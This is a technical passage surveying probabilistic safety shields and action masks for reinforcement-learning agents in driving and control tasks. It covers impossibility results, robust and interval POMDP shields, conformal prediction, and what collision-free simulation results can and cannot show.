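*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) measures how restrictive an absolute guarantee can be. In one test, on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, a classical shield blocked every action that could ever lead to the pit. It allowed only 2 percent of the choices made by an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety.

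A common remedy is the δ-shield, which blocks an action if the ratio of its risk to that of the safest action in the same state is too high. Their small example shows the flaw, here adapted to driving and with risks far above those of a real road. A car comes up behind two slow lorries in turn. Overtaking each lorry carries a 10 percent crash risk, and staying behind it is safe. The trip ends at a junction with a 10 percent crash risk whatever the car does. The crash risk for the whole trip must not exceed 20 percent.

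| Lorries overtaken | Crash risk for the trip |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 19% |
| Both | 27.1% |

Behind either lorry, the safest course carries a 10 percent risk for the rest of the trip, and overtaking raises that to 19 percent. A δ-shield that accepts up to twice the lowest risk therefore permits both manoeuvres, which together take the trip over its limit. With ten lorries in a row, the shield would permit overtaking each one, and the total risk would be 69 percent.

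A correct shield has to take the car's history into account. Overtaking the second lorry is acceptable if the car stayed behind the first one, but not if it overtook the first one too. The car's position, speed and surroundings are the same in both cases, so an ordinary safety function φ(s, a) returns the same value for both unless the designers add the risk already taken to the state.

The δ-shield can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk, twice its risk is still zero, so the δ-shield blocks everything a classical shield blocks. This happened in all four tasks that Heck and colleagues tested.

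### No shield can keep the limit and allow every safe policy

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one with access to the full history, can enforce the limit without ever interfering with a policy that already meets it. In their counterexample, a car arrives at junction A or junction B with equal probability. At either one it can wait, which is safe, or pull out, which always causes a crash. The limit on the crash probability is 0.5.

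| At junction A | At junction B | Crash probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0 | Yes |
| Pull out | Wait | 0.5 | Yes |
| Wait | Pull out | 0.5 | Yes |
| Pull out | Pull out | 1 | No |

Suppose the car has reached A and the policy proposes to pull out. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the policy in the second row, which is within the limit. To allow every safe policy, the shield must let the car pull out at A and, for the same reason, at B. But then it also allows the policy in the last row, which crashes every time.

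The conflict arises because the limit applies to all the drives a policy could produce, while a shield has information about only one of them. On a drive that reaches A, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done at B. The proof extends to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of zero there is no conflict, because only the policy that waits at both junctions is safe, and a classical shield allows that policy and no other.

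### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A designer therefore has to give something up, and Heck and colleagues define shields for the different choices.

The optimistic shield calculates as if the policy made the safest possible choice on every branch the car did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk along the actual drive:

$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big]$$

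Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the drive up to step *k*, and $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk from the state at that step. $Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the risk if the car chooses $d_k$ now and the safest options afterwards. The shield intervenes when the total exceeds the limit minus the lowest achievable risk for the whole trip. Pulling out at A adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is just within the limit, so the shield permits it. The same calculation permits pulling out at B. The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it also permits the fourth policy.

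The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy will take the riskiest action on every other branch. At A, it calculates the risk as if the policy would pull out at B, so it blocks pulling out at A. It blocks pulling out at B for the same reason. The shield always keeps the policy within the limit, but it blocks both policies that have a crash probability of 0.5.

A saturated shield keeps risk within the limit and can't permit any further policy without exceeding it. With the two junctions, it permits pulling out at one and blocks it at the other. Many saturated shields usually exist, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step, starting with a classical shield and going through a log of the agent's choices. They permit each choice if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order matters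 because an early choice can use up the risk allowance that a more useful one would have needed.

The shield can also be built while the agent is running, but each update has to wait until the drive is over. If the shield changed during a drive, it would permit pulling out at A on drives that reach A, and at B on drives that reach B. The car would then crash every time, even though each version of the shield is safe by itself.

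The table shows results from a simulated drone delivery task. The agent pursued reward and ignored safety, and without a shield it reached a bad state with 24 percent probability. Each cell gives the share of choices the shield allowed, followed by the remaining risk.

| Limit on risk | Classical | δ-shield, additive version | Built while running | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.7%, 0% | 21.1%, 0.1% | 21.4%, 0.9% | 21.8%, 1.0% |
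| 5% | 20.7%, 0% | 21.1%, 0.1% | 25.4%, 4.9% | 25.9%, 5.0% |
| 20% | 20.7%, 0% | 100%, 24.0% | 53.8%, 16.0% | 65.6%, 20.0% |

At a limit of 20 percent, the new shields allow about three times as many choices as the classical one. At 1 percent they allow barely more than the classical one, and a limit for road traffic would be much lower. The gain also depends on the policy. For an agent trained to prefer safe choices, the shield built from a log raised the share of choices allowed at the 1 percent limit from 55 to 83 percent. Across the tasks, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as the classical one, and the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous ones.

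### Risk budgets and uncertain traffic models

These shields require the exact probability of each possible next state. In traffic, somebody has to estimate how often drivers brake or cut in. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes a confidence interval for each transition probability from sampled data. Its shield then assumes the worst values within those intervals.

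The shield also requires the agent to allocate its remaining risk budget among the possible next states before each step. It then checks that the expected budget, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, does not exceed the current one. Before the two junctions, an agent with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to A and 0 to B, and it could then pull out only at A. Every safe policy has an allocation that passes this check, but the policy that pulls out at both junctions has none. The agent's allocation supplies the missing information about the other branch, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can prove that their shield is both safe and close to optimal without contradicting the impossibility theorem.

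In the experiments, a shield built as if the estimated probabilities were exact often missed the required safety level when there were few samples. The robust shields met it but had lower rewards. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes too wide to construct a robust shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to measure a rare violation, so the support for the robust shields comes mainly from the theorem. Sampling alone can't prove that an event never happens. The designers must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each possible one.

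*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead divides the risk over time. Each step has its own risk limit, and these limits add up to at most the limit for the whole episode. The car may execute a proposed action only if the risk of taking it and then following a backup policy trained purely for safety is below that step's limit. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

This bounds total risk for any policy, but it can be very cautious. In the lorry example, dividing 20 percent equally over three steps allows 6.7 percent per step. Even the safest course has a risk of 10 percent, so the backup policy drives the whole way, although overtaking once would have been acceptable. The simpler rule makes learning easier, though. On four tasks with known probabilities, agents using it earned higher returns than those using an earlier shield in which the agent allocates a budget.

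The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designers know. If they know the exact probabilities, it holds from the first step of training. If they have to estimate them, it holds with high confidence once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of trials grows with (*H*/ε)², where *H* is the number of steps within which a danger must appear and ε is the tolerated error. For 20 steps and an error of one in a thousand, this factor is 400 million, which must then be multiplied by the number of states. If the designers have no model, the theorem guarantees safety only once learning has converged.

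Many learned shields, like the one-second mask, check only the next step or two. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with an agent that chooses among options, which are whole manoeuvres such as driving to the next intersection. The agent learns to estimate the probability that each option will finish safely. On a simulated street map with random disturbances, shielding options led to 75 to 98 percent fewer violations than shielding single steps.

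However, the method reweights options and doesn't forbid them. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to an option that is safe one time in ten, and 0.1 to one that is always safe. Multiplying by the safety estimates and rescaling still leaves the dangerous option with a probability of 0.47. The paper proves that the safety estimate is well defined, but it doesn't prove that the total risk stays below any limit. Its experiments also assume sensors without noise.

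### A correct mask with the wrong state

At 30 metres per second, the stopping-distance mask allows the car to keep its speed only if the gap is at least 105 metres. Suppose the gap is 90 metres, but the perception software reports 110. The mask allows the car to keep its speed, and one second later the car is 60 metres from the lorry and can no longer stop in time. The safety function was correct for the state it received, but the perception error had made that state wrong.

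Requiring a gap of 125 metres would cover distance errors of up to 20 metres, but not a lorry that the network misses or classifies as an overhead sign. The designers can only estimate how often the network makes those mistakes.

The standard model for perception error is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The controller receives only an observation, such as "gap free", whose probability depends on the true state. It uses its past observations and actions to compute a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. If the observation error rates are uncertain, a single belief can be misleadingly precise.

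### Interval POMDP shielding

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace the single belief with a set of beliefs. Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers collect labelled data and count how often the perception software produces each output in each true state. From the counts they compute Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are confidence intervals for a proportion that remain valid for small samples.
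2. They build an ordinary shield for a car with perfect perception. It lists the actions that keep the car inside a safe set with a probability of at least γ.
3. After each action and observation, the program updates the beliefs with the known dynamics and every error rate the intervals allow. The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so linear programming finds a lower and an upper bound for the probability of each state. The resulting set may include impossible beliefs but never leaves out a possible one.
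4. The shield admits an action only if its probability of being on the list is at least β under every belief in the set.

Their two-state example translates easily into a lane change. The gap is free with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports "free" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when the gap is free, and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is occupied. It now reports "free". The lowest possible probability that the gap really is free is

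$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54$$

and the highest is 0.87. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks the lane change. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would compute 0.73 and allow it.

The theorem contains two probabilities, one inside the other:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\Big] \ge \lambda$$

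All the intervals contain the true error rates with confidence at least λ over the labelled data. If they do, the system stays in its safe set for *H* steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. This bound shrinks quickly as *H* grows, and with β = 0.95 and γ = 1 it is 36 percent after 20 steps. A 99 percent guarantee of staying in the safe set for an hour of driving, at one decision a second, would require a risk below about three in a million at each step.

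Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four simulated tasks, with 200 runs for each setting. In TaxiNet, the agent steers an aircraft along a runway, with perception error rates taken from a real vision system. Obstacle is a grid with 50 states but only three observations. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole. Refuel is a grid in which the agent can't directly observe a crash or an empty tank. Each cell below gives the results at the threshold with the fewest failures, as the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck because the shield blocked every action, and finished safely.

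| Task (states, steps) | Interval shield | Single belief | Sampled beliefs | Latest observation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (16, 20) | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 |
| Obstacle (50, 25) | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 1 / 99 / 0 |
| CartPole (82, 15) | too slow | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| Refuel (344, 30) | too slow | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |

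Where it could run, the interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield, although their confidence intervals overlap on TaxiNet. It still failed in a quarter of the TaxiNet runs, because no shield can recover information missing from the camera input. When the thresholds were chosen to maximize safe runs, the single-belief shield finished 63 percent of TaxiNet runs safely, compared with 53 percent for the interval shield. With thresholds chosen the same way, the simplest shield finished 97 percent of Refuel runs safely and failed in 3 percent. In CartPole, the observation nearly identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters.

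A stuck run doesn't count as a failure in these experiments, but a car on a motorway still has to act. It would need a fail-safe manoeuvre that is safe under the same uncertain beliefs, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

The guarantee also assumes that the designers know the dynamics exactly, which in traffic would include how other drivers behave. It covers a finite model, so any error from dividing continuous positions and speeds into cells needs a separate bound. One decision took 83 milliseconds on TaxiNet, which has 16 states. The method was impractical with 82 states, far fewer than a coarse model of one car on a road needs.

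For driving, the most serious limitation may be how a POMDP treats repeated errors. It assumes that, given the true state, perception errors are independent from one step to the next. If a detector misses one vehicle in ten, three misses in a row have a probability of one in a thousand under this assumption. But if the detector misses a vehicle because of its unusual shape or colour, it will probably miss that vehicle in every frame, and the probability of three misses in a row is closer to one in ten.

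### Conformal prediction and exchangeable data

Conformal prediction is another way to account for perception error. It converts the network's output into a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. A shield then permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. The method works with any network, but it requires new cases to be exchangeable (statistically interchangeable) with those used for calibration.

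A driving policy can easily violate this condition. Suppose tight gaps make up 1 percent of the calibration images, and the set is wrong in all of them but right everywhere else. Coverage is then 99 percent, as promised. If a new policy spends 20 percent of its time in tight gaps, coverage falls to 80 percent, although the camera and the network haven't changed. The interval method estimates errors separately for each state, so visiting some states more often doesn't invalidate it. Both methods can become invalid if the error rates themselves change, for example in fog that the labelled data didn't include. Versions of conformal prediction exist for some kinds of shift.

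Scarbro and Mangal compared their interval shield with a conformal shield they had helped develop, using a simulated TaxiNet. At its highest confidence setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent. The interval shield failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent. At a lower confidence setting, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75 percent of runs. The comparison assumed no shift in the data, so it didn't test what happens when exchangeability fails.

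### What each probability refers to

The methods all express their guarantees as probabilities, but over different things.

| Method | Probability over runs or steps | Probability over data |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic or saturated shield | Whole episodes, in a known model | None |
| Robust shield with allocated budgets | Whole episodes, for every model within the intervals | Sampled transitions |
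| Limits for each step (*RECREG*) | Steps, adding up to a limit for the episode | None if the model is exact, otherwise sampled transitions |
| Interval POMDP shield | Each step, multiplied over a fixed number of steps | Labelled perception data |
| Conformal prediction set | One prediction | Calibration data and the new case together |
| Reweighted options | One manoeuvre, as an estimate without a guarantee | None |

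The meaning of a 99 percent figure therefore depends on what it applies to. If it applies to whole trips, up to one trip in a hundred may end in a collision. If it applies to each step, there is practically no guarantee for an hour with 3,600 decisions. If it is the confidence in the data, and a hundred teams each collect their own data and build a shield, about one team may get intervals that miss the true values. The theorem then guarantees nothing for any of that team's drives, and the team can't detect the problem from its data.

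## What simulation experiments have found

Researchers use simulation to measure how well the car drives, how fast it learns and how much computing the mask needs, none of which a theorem about the mask covers. They also count violations, but a simulation can expose a false premise in a proof only where the simulator behaves differently from the proof's model.

### Verified filters on a pendulum and a drone

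Krasowski and colleagues ran a closely controlled comparison of masking, replacement and projection on two balancing tasks, neither involving cars. In one, the agent had to keep an inverted pendulum upright, and in the other it had to hold a small drone at one point in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. They computed one control invariant set for each task and used it in all three filters, so the filters differed only in how they corrected the agent. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, both with and without the filters.

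No filtered agent broke a safety limit. The unfiltered agents did so during training, even after their performance had levelled off.

The result of zero was expected because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the safe set was designed to handle, so the premises of the proof held by construction. The result confirms that the code implements the mathematics, but it is not evidence of what would happen in a gust stronger than the assumed maximum.

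On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest reward on average over the five algorithms, ahead of masking and projection. Replacement also seemed to intervene least, though its rate is only loosely comparable with masking's. For replacement and projection, the intervention rate is the share of steps in which the filter changed the action. Masking doesn't change actions after the agent chooses them, so Krasowski and colleagues instead compared the size of the allowed set with its size when the drone is at rest. Masking performed well with a short list of separate actions, like the four on the motorway, but the version for continuous commands gave mixed results on the drone. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters for driving.

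A fixed penalty for each filter intervention raised the reward and lowered the intervention rate, for both replacement and projection. With the penalty, the filtered agents outperformed the average of the unfiltered ones.

In 2024 Stolz and colleagues obtained a different ranking with better masks for continuous commands. They used one learning algorithm, ten seeds and four tasks. The ray mask, described earlier, shrinks the whole command range towards the centre of the allowed range. With the generator mask, the agent picks a point in a cube, and a linear map turns it into an allowed command. The table gives average returns, which are comparable only within a row.

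| Task | Share of actions allowed | No filter | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around an obstacle | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 |
| Drone in a plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Two-legged walker | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

Masks and replacement came out about level on the drones, and the masks were clearly ahead on the other two tasks.

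The walker's mask limits the total power of the joints, as a battery might, and is not a safety constraint. It greatly improved the agent's return, but that result needs careful interpretation. The simulation ended an episode as soon as the agent exceeded the limit, and more than 92 percent of all possible actions exceed it, so the unfiltered agent's return of 1 mostly reflects episodes that ended almost at once. When Stolz and colleagues stopped enforcing the limit, the unfiltered agent did slightly better than the ray mask, while using forbidden actions nearly all the time.

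Two driving comparisons that Krasowski and colleagues cite don't settle whether masking or projection works better either. Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents learned adaptive cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. Wang found that a masked agent reached its goal less often than one that used continuous commands with projection, but the masked agent had only three actions, which may have been too few.

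### Lane changes in recorded traffic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) remains useful because it tried every combination of training and testing with and without a verified mask. The experiment used 5.1 hours of drone recordings of German motorway traffic, cut into scenarios of about 12.5 seconds with one vehicle removed from each. The agent had to drive from the removed vehicle's first position to its last. It trained on 80 percent of the scenarios and was tested on the rest.

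The agent could stay in its lane or change to the left or right. The mask checked each manoeuvre against all the positions other vehicles could reach, as Wang and Althoff's motorway filter does. If no manoeuvre passed, a verified cruise control took over as the fail-safe. The researchers trained two networks, one with memory and one without, and tested the effect of the mask by training each both with and without it.

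| Network | Mask | Test scenarios with a collision | Test scenarios in which the car reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | No | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| With memory | Yes | 0% | 87.5% |
| Without memory | No | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Without memory | Yes | 0% | 75.4% |

The mask prevented about one collision per hundred scenarios, but it made the car miss its goal in 8 to 22 more per hundred. Missing the goal means that the car did not end up where the human driver had, which isn't dangerous. The masked cars drove at almost the same average speed as the human drivers but were more cautious in dense traffic, where the predicted positions of other vehicles left little free road. The mask therefore probably made them miss lane changes rather than drive more slowly.

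The zeros exclude collisions that other vehicles caused. When a recorded vehicle, which cannot react, drove into the back of the agent's car, the researchers dropped the scenario from the evaluation. This follows the principle of legal safety, and some such rule is hard to avoid with recorded traffic. But it also removes any case in which the masked car braked and a real driver behind might not have reacted in time. The paper does not report how many scenarios the researchers dropped. It also does not report how often the fail-safe controller acted, so it is unclear how much of the driving the learned policy did.

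The masked agents also never broke the safe following distance, whereas the human drivers sometimes did. The formula for that distance assumes that every car can brake at 11.5 metres per second squared and that the following car reacts within 0.32 seconds. Two cars at 30 metres per second then need a gap of only 9.6 metres, compared with 79 metres in the RSS example above. Under more pessimistic assumptions, the same drives would have included violations.

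### Removing the mask, or adding it late

Huang and Ontañón's game-playing agents remained partly effective when they lost their mask, but the lane-changing agents did much worse. Without the mask, the network with memory collided in 23 percent of the test scenarios and the one without memory in 27 percent, compared with about 1 percent for agents that had never had a mask. The formerly masked agents also reached their goals less often, by 25 percent with memory and 62 percent without.

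Krasowski, Wang and Althoff's explanation is that a masked agent never gets into a dangerous situation during training, so it never receives the penalty that would teach it to avoid one. Their derivation also leaves the probabilities of the allowed actions unrescaled in the learning update. This resembles naive masking, so the updates may have added to the problem by shifting the scores of actions the agent never tried.

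Whatever the cause, a network like this is no backup if the mask fails on the road, for instance because the car's sensors have missed a vehicle. Without a working mask, it is far more dangerous than a network that learned from its own simulated crashes.

In the opposite test, agents trained without the mask were tested with it switched on. They caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87 percent of scenarios, as often as the masked network with memory and more often than the masked network without memory. Adding the mask only at the end led to a worse choice in the small decision tree from Kalweit and colleagues, but it did not worsen results here, at least with three manoeuvres and 12-second scenarios. When all training takes place in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, this experiment gives no safety or final-performance reason to train with the mask. On a real vehicle, the mask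 would have to be active from the start of training.

### Distance rules in simulated motorway traffic

Two later studies replace the prediction of all reachable positions with formulas for safe distances, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly.

In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) trained agents on a three-lane motorway in a proprietary simulator. Their braking criterion is similar to the RSS following distance but simpler. It assumes that both vehicles brake equally hard and requires that a minimum gap remain. The agents used continuous commands, ready-made manoeuvres such as a lane change of about five seconds, or both. They compared four such designs, with ten training runs each. The design that combined continuous speed control with ready-made lane changes earned the highest average reward and varied least between runs. All four drove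 better than a conservative rule-based driver.

None of the agents crashed during training or evaluation. But every learned policy had the limits built in, so the experiment cannot show how many crashes the limits prevented. The surrounding vehicles followed deterministic rules that imitate human driving.

The test for a lane change is also weaker than the one in the 2020 study. It assumes that the car jumps straight to the target lane while all other vehicles stay where they are, and checks the braking criterion there and at points in between. The program repeats this test at every time step and abandons the lane change if it fails. The test therefore detects a vehicle that accelerates or moves over during the manoeuvre only after it has begun to do so, whereas a set-based prediction would have allowed for that possibility beforehand.

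*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The agent could speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lane. The program checks the distance to the vehicles ahead and behind in the car's own lane and the next one, and looks up the four results in a hand-written table of allowed actions. If the table doesn't allow the agent's first choice, a second network trained without that action chooses again. If that choice isn't allowed either, a third network chooses between the two remaining actions, and if its choice is also not allowed, the car takes the last one. The method needs 11 networks, one for each possible set of two or more actions. The table below gives the share of episodes without a collision. In the adversarial settings, a neighbouring vehicle could force its way into the agent's lane once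 per episode.

| Setting | No mask | Penalty with adjustable weight | Simple distance check | Distance check with lane rules | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Merging, adversarial | 62.0% | 48.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
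| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 85.8% | 92.7% |

In normal traffic, all three distance checks prevented nearly every collision, but their results differed when other drivers misbehaved. On two lanes, adding a module with rules for vehicles close to a lane marking raised the simple check's result from 38 to 87.5 percent. The eleven networks and the redesigned reward added about five more percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better test of which actions are safe, rather than from better learning.

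On three lanes, the full method had no collisions in normal traffic but collided in 13.4 percent of episodes when neighbouring vehicles forced their way in. The average reward fell from 251 to 144, and the average speed from 7.3 to 6.7 metres per second. The paper's conclusion describes collision-free behaviour in both training and deployment, but this matches the results only for normal traffic. The training figures show no collisions in the adversarial two-lane setting, yet the trained agent crashed in 7.1 percent of episodes there. The paper does not explain the difference.

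Yan and colleagues appear to count every collision, whoever caused it. The 2020 study's counting rule would have excluded many of the adversarial collisions, because a driver who forces a way into an occupied space is at fault. The 13.4 percent figure therefore does not prove that this mask is worse than the verified one.

The table of allowed actions has weaknesses that a verified mask would not. If the vehicle behind is too close and the road ahead is clear, the table forbids slowing down. If the gaps ahead and behind are both too small and the car can't change lane, the only action it allows is holding the present speed. This ensures that the agent always has an action available, but the table marks that action as safe even though it has passed no distance check. In the example of the stopped lorry, holding the speed in that state leads to a crash.

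The conditions were also easier than on a real motorway. The agent's top speed was 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), and the simulator supplied the exact position of every vehicle. At the assumed deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 75 metres from 30 metres per second.

### What the masks enforced

A mask can also omit any check for collisions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes dynamic masking, also in CARLA. The agent chooses a steering angle from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right) in steps of 0.1, and the mask allows only angles within 0.2 of the current one. This prevents jerky steering, but the mask still permits a gentle turn into a wall.

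Delavari and colleagues tested the agents on 11 routes, five times each. The agent with the mask completed 35 of the 55 drives, as did the unmasked agent, which could choose any steering angle up to half lock. The masked agent completed every drive on the straight routes but only a quarter of those on routes with one turn, where the unmasked agent completed three quarters. An agent that chose the change in steering rather than the angle completed 43 drives. These differences are small, given that each agent's 55 drives amount to about 11 separate tests. The agents always took the action they rated highest, and repeated drives on the same route mostly seem to have ended the same way. A collision ended the drive, but the results don't separate collisions from other failures, such as leaving the lane or stopping for too long.

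Other driving masks encode traffic rules. According to Delavari and colleagues, Rudolf and colleagues used fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, to rule out overtaking on the right and cutting off faster traffic. Guo and colleagues enforced speed limits and banned illegal turns at junctions. Isele and colleagues removed actions that a probabilistic traffic forecast marked as unsafe. Delavari and colleagues conclude from these and similar studies, including the verified lane-changing mask, that masking "consistently accelerates learning, enforces safety, and improves policy robustness". This conclusion does not distinguish between a mask that accounts for every position another car can reach and one that enforces a speed limit.

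The table sets the claims beside what the filters enforced and what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Claim | Property enforced | Quantities measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues, pendulum and drone | Hard safety guarantee | The system stays in a control invariant set | Violations, reward, intervention rate |
| Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, lane changes | Guaranteed safety in all scenarios | The manoeuvre avoids all predicted positions of other vehicles | Collisions the car caused, distance violations, goals reached |
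| Stolz and colleagues, continuous masks | The agent executes only relevant actions | The command lies in a given set, chosen for safety or for power | Return, computing time |
| De Cooman and Suykens, motorway manoeuvres | Complete safety in the simulator used | The braking criterion holds | Crashes, reward, smoothness of lane changes |
| Yan and colleagues, motorway and ramps | Collision-free training and deployment | The action appears in a table based on distance checks | Collisions, speed, reward |
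| Delavari and colleagues, town routes | A good compromise between fast learning, safe control and route completion | The steering angle changes by at most 0.2 per step | Routes completed, reward, distance from lane centre |

The pendulum and drone experiments measured the same property that the filter enforced, so they check the implementation. The motorway studies enforced a braking criterion, which is a rule about distances, but measured crashes. Whether obeying the rule prevents crashes depends on how the other vehicles behave, so the crash rates of zero among rule-following vehicles and 13.4 percent among aggressive ones reflect the traffic as much as the mask. No reported figure for the steering mask measures safety alone.

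### Driving at the edge of what is allowed

In the earlier lorry example, the network held its speed until the mask allowed only full braking. The evidence on whether trained policies do the same is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that agents rely on the filter. With projection, the corrected action usually lies exactly on the boundary of the allowed set. Krasowski and colleagues observed that this often left the agent with fewer safe actions at the next step, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the set to almost nothing. In the walker task, the agent without a power limit spent nearly all its time above that limit, so the reward clearly favoured exceeding it. When Krasowski, Wang and Althoff removed the mask, the collision rates were 23 and 27 percent, which shows that their networks would readily choose manoeuvres the mask had been blocking.

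None of these results show how close the masked cars came to the limit while the mask was on. The lane-changing agents kept their safe distance throughout and drove at human speeds, but they could have done so with a comfortable margin or with none. The violation count would be zero either way. The average gap beyond the required distance, or the share of time in which the mask left only one action, would be more informative.

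The penalty for interventions is the only remedy with experimental support. It made the agents on the drone task rely less on the filter. De Cooman and Suykens found that hard limits weren't enough to keep passengers comfortable. Their agent with continuous commands obeyed the same braking criterion as the others and had extra training for smoothness, but many of its lane changes were still too abrupt. The agents with ready-made lane changes took about five seconds per change because the designers had set that duration.

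### Learning speed and computing time

Masks often reduce the number of steps an agent needs to learn, because it has fewer actions to try. The masked lane-changing agents needed one million steps, compared with three million for the unmasked ones. On the drone and pendulum tasks, the filtered agents learned about as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster, and started from a higher reward.

Training took longer with the steering mask, although Delavari and colleagues had expected the mask to speed it up. The agent with the mask needed 2.75 million steps to reach a set level of reward, while the agent with the same range of angles and no mask needed 1.88 million. The agent that chose changes in steering was the fastest, at 1.02 million steps.

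In the lane-changing experiment, the masked agents needed only a third as many training steps as the unmasked agents, but their training took about 16 times as long. Each step took 49 times as long (5.46 seconds rather than 0.112), mostly because the mask requires generating every possible trajectory and comparing it with the predicted positions of the other vehicles. An unmasked agent needs only the trajectory it has chosen. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff write that the code needs optimising before real vehicles can benefit from learning in fewer steps.

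When the allowed set is known, applying it can be fast. On the walker, whose power limit never changes, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as no filter, replacement 2.5 times and the ray mask 2.7 times. Stolz and colleagues also tried the most literal translation of the masking formula to continuous commands. It finds each command by a long random walk through the allowed set, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of command dimensions. With the walker's six dimensions, it took about 170 times as long as no filter, so they left it out of that test.

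## What zero violations in simulation can show

The masked agents in the pendulum, drone and lane-changing experiments broke no constraints in simulation. How much this adds to a proof depends on how many assumptions the simulator shares with the mask and how many independent simulations the researchers ran.

### Every behaviour of a model, or a sample of runs

The proof for the stopping-distance mask covers every sequence of allowed actions from every gap in which the car can still stop. Each simulation run tests one starting state and one sequence of actions, so ten thousand runs without a violation confirm only those ten thousand cases. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton et al., 2022) gives this limit of testing as a reason for using reachability analysis.

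One collision in simulation refutes the claim that the simulated car never crashes, but no number of collision-free runs can prove it. But a test runs the actual program, including parts that the proof leaves out, such as the code that reads in the positions of other vehicles. The proof applies to a real road only if the model is conformant, and the test result applies only if the simulator behaves like the road in the respects that matter.

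### When the mask and the simulator share a model

Suppose a team designs the stopping-distance mask for a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The team then programs a simulator with the same equations, gives the mask the exact gap to the lorry and runs a million approaches. None ends in a collision. As with the pendulum and the drone, no other result was possible if the code was correct.

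In the earlier table, the masked car starts braking at a gap of 80 metres and stops with 5 metres to spare. On the wet road, where it brakes at only 5 metres per second squared, it hits the lorry at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour). If the brakes are as strong as assumed but respond half a second late, it hits the lorry at 11 metres per second. Neither crash could appear in the million simulated runs, or in a billion more, because the simulated car always brakes at 6 metres per second squared and without delay.

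The same limit applies to assumptions about traffic and perception. If the simulated drivers never brake harder than the mask assumes, the test can't show what happens when a real driver does. If the team gives the simulator weaker brakes, late responses or noisy positions, the violations indicate how much error the mask can tolerate.

### Errors that a simulation can find

Checking the code in simulation is still worthwhile, because a wrong sign or mixed-up units can break the guarantee even when the theorem is correct. Simulation can also reveal a part of the system that nobody verified.

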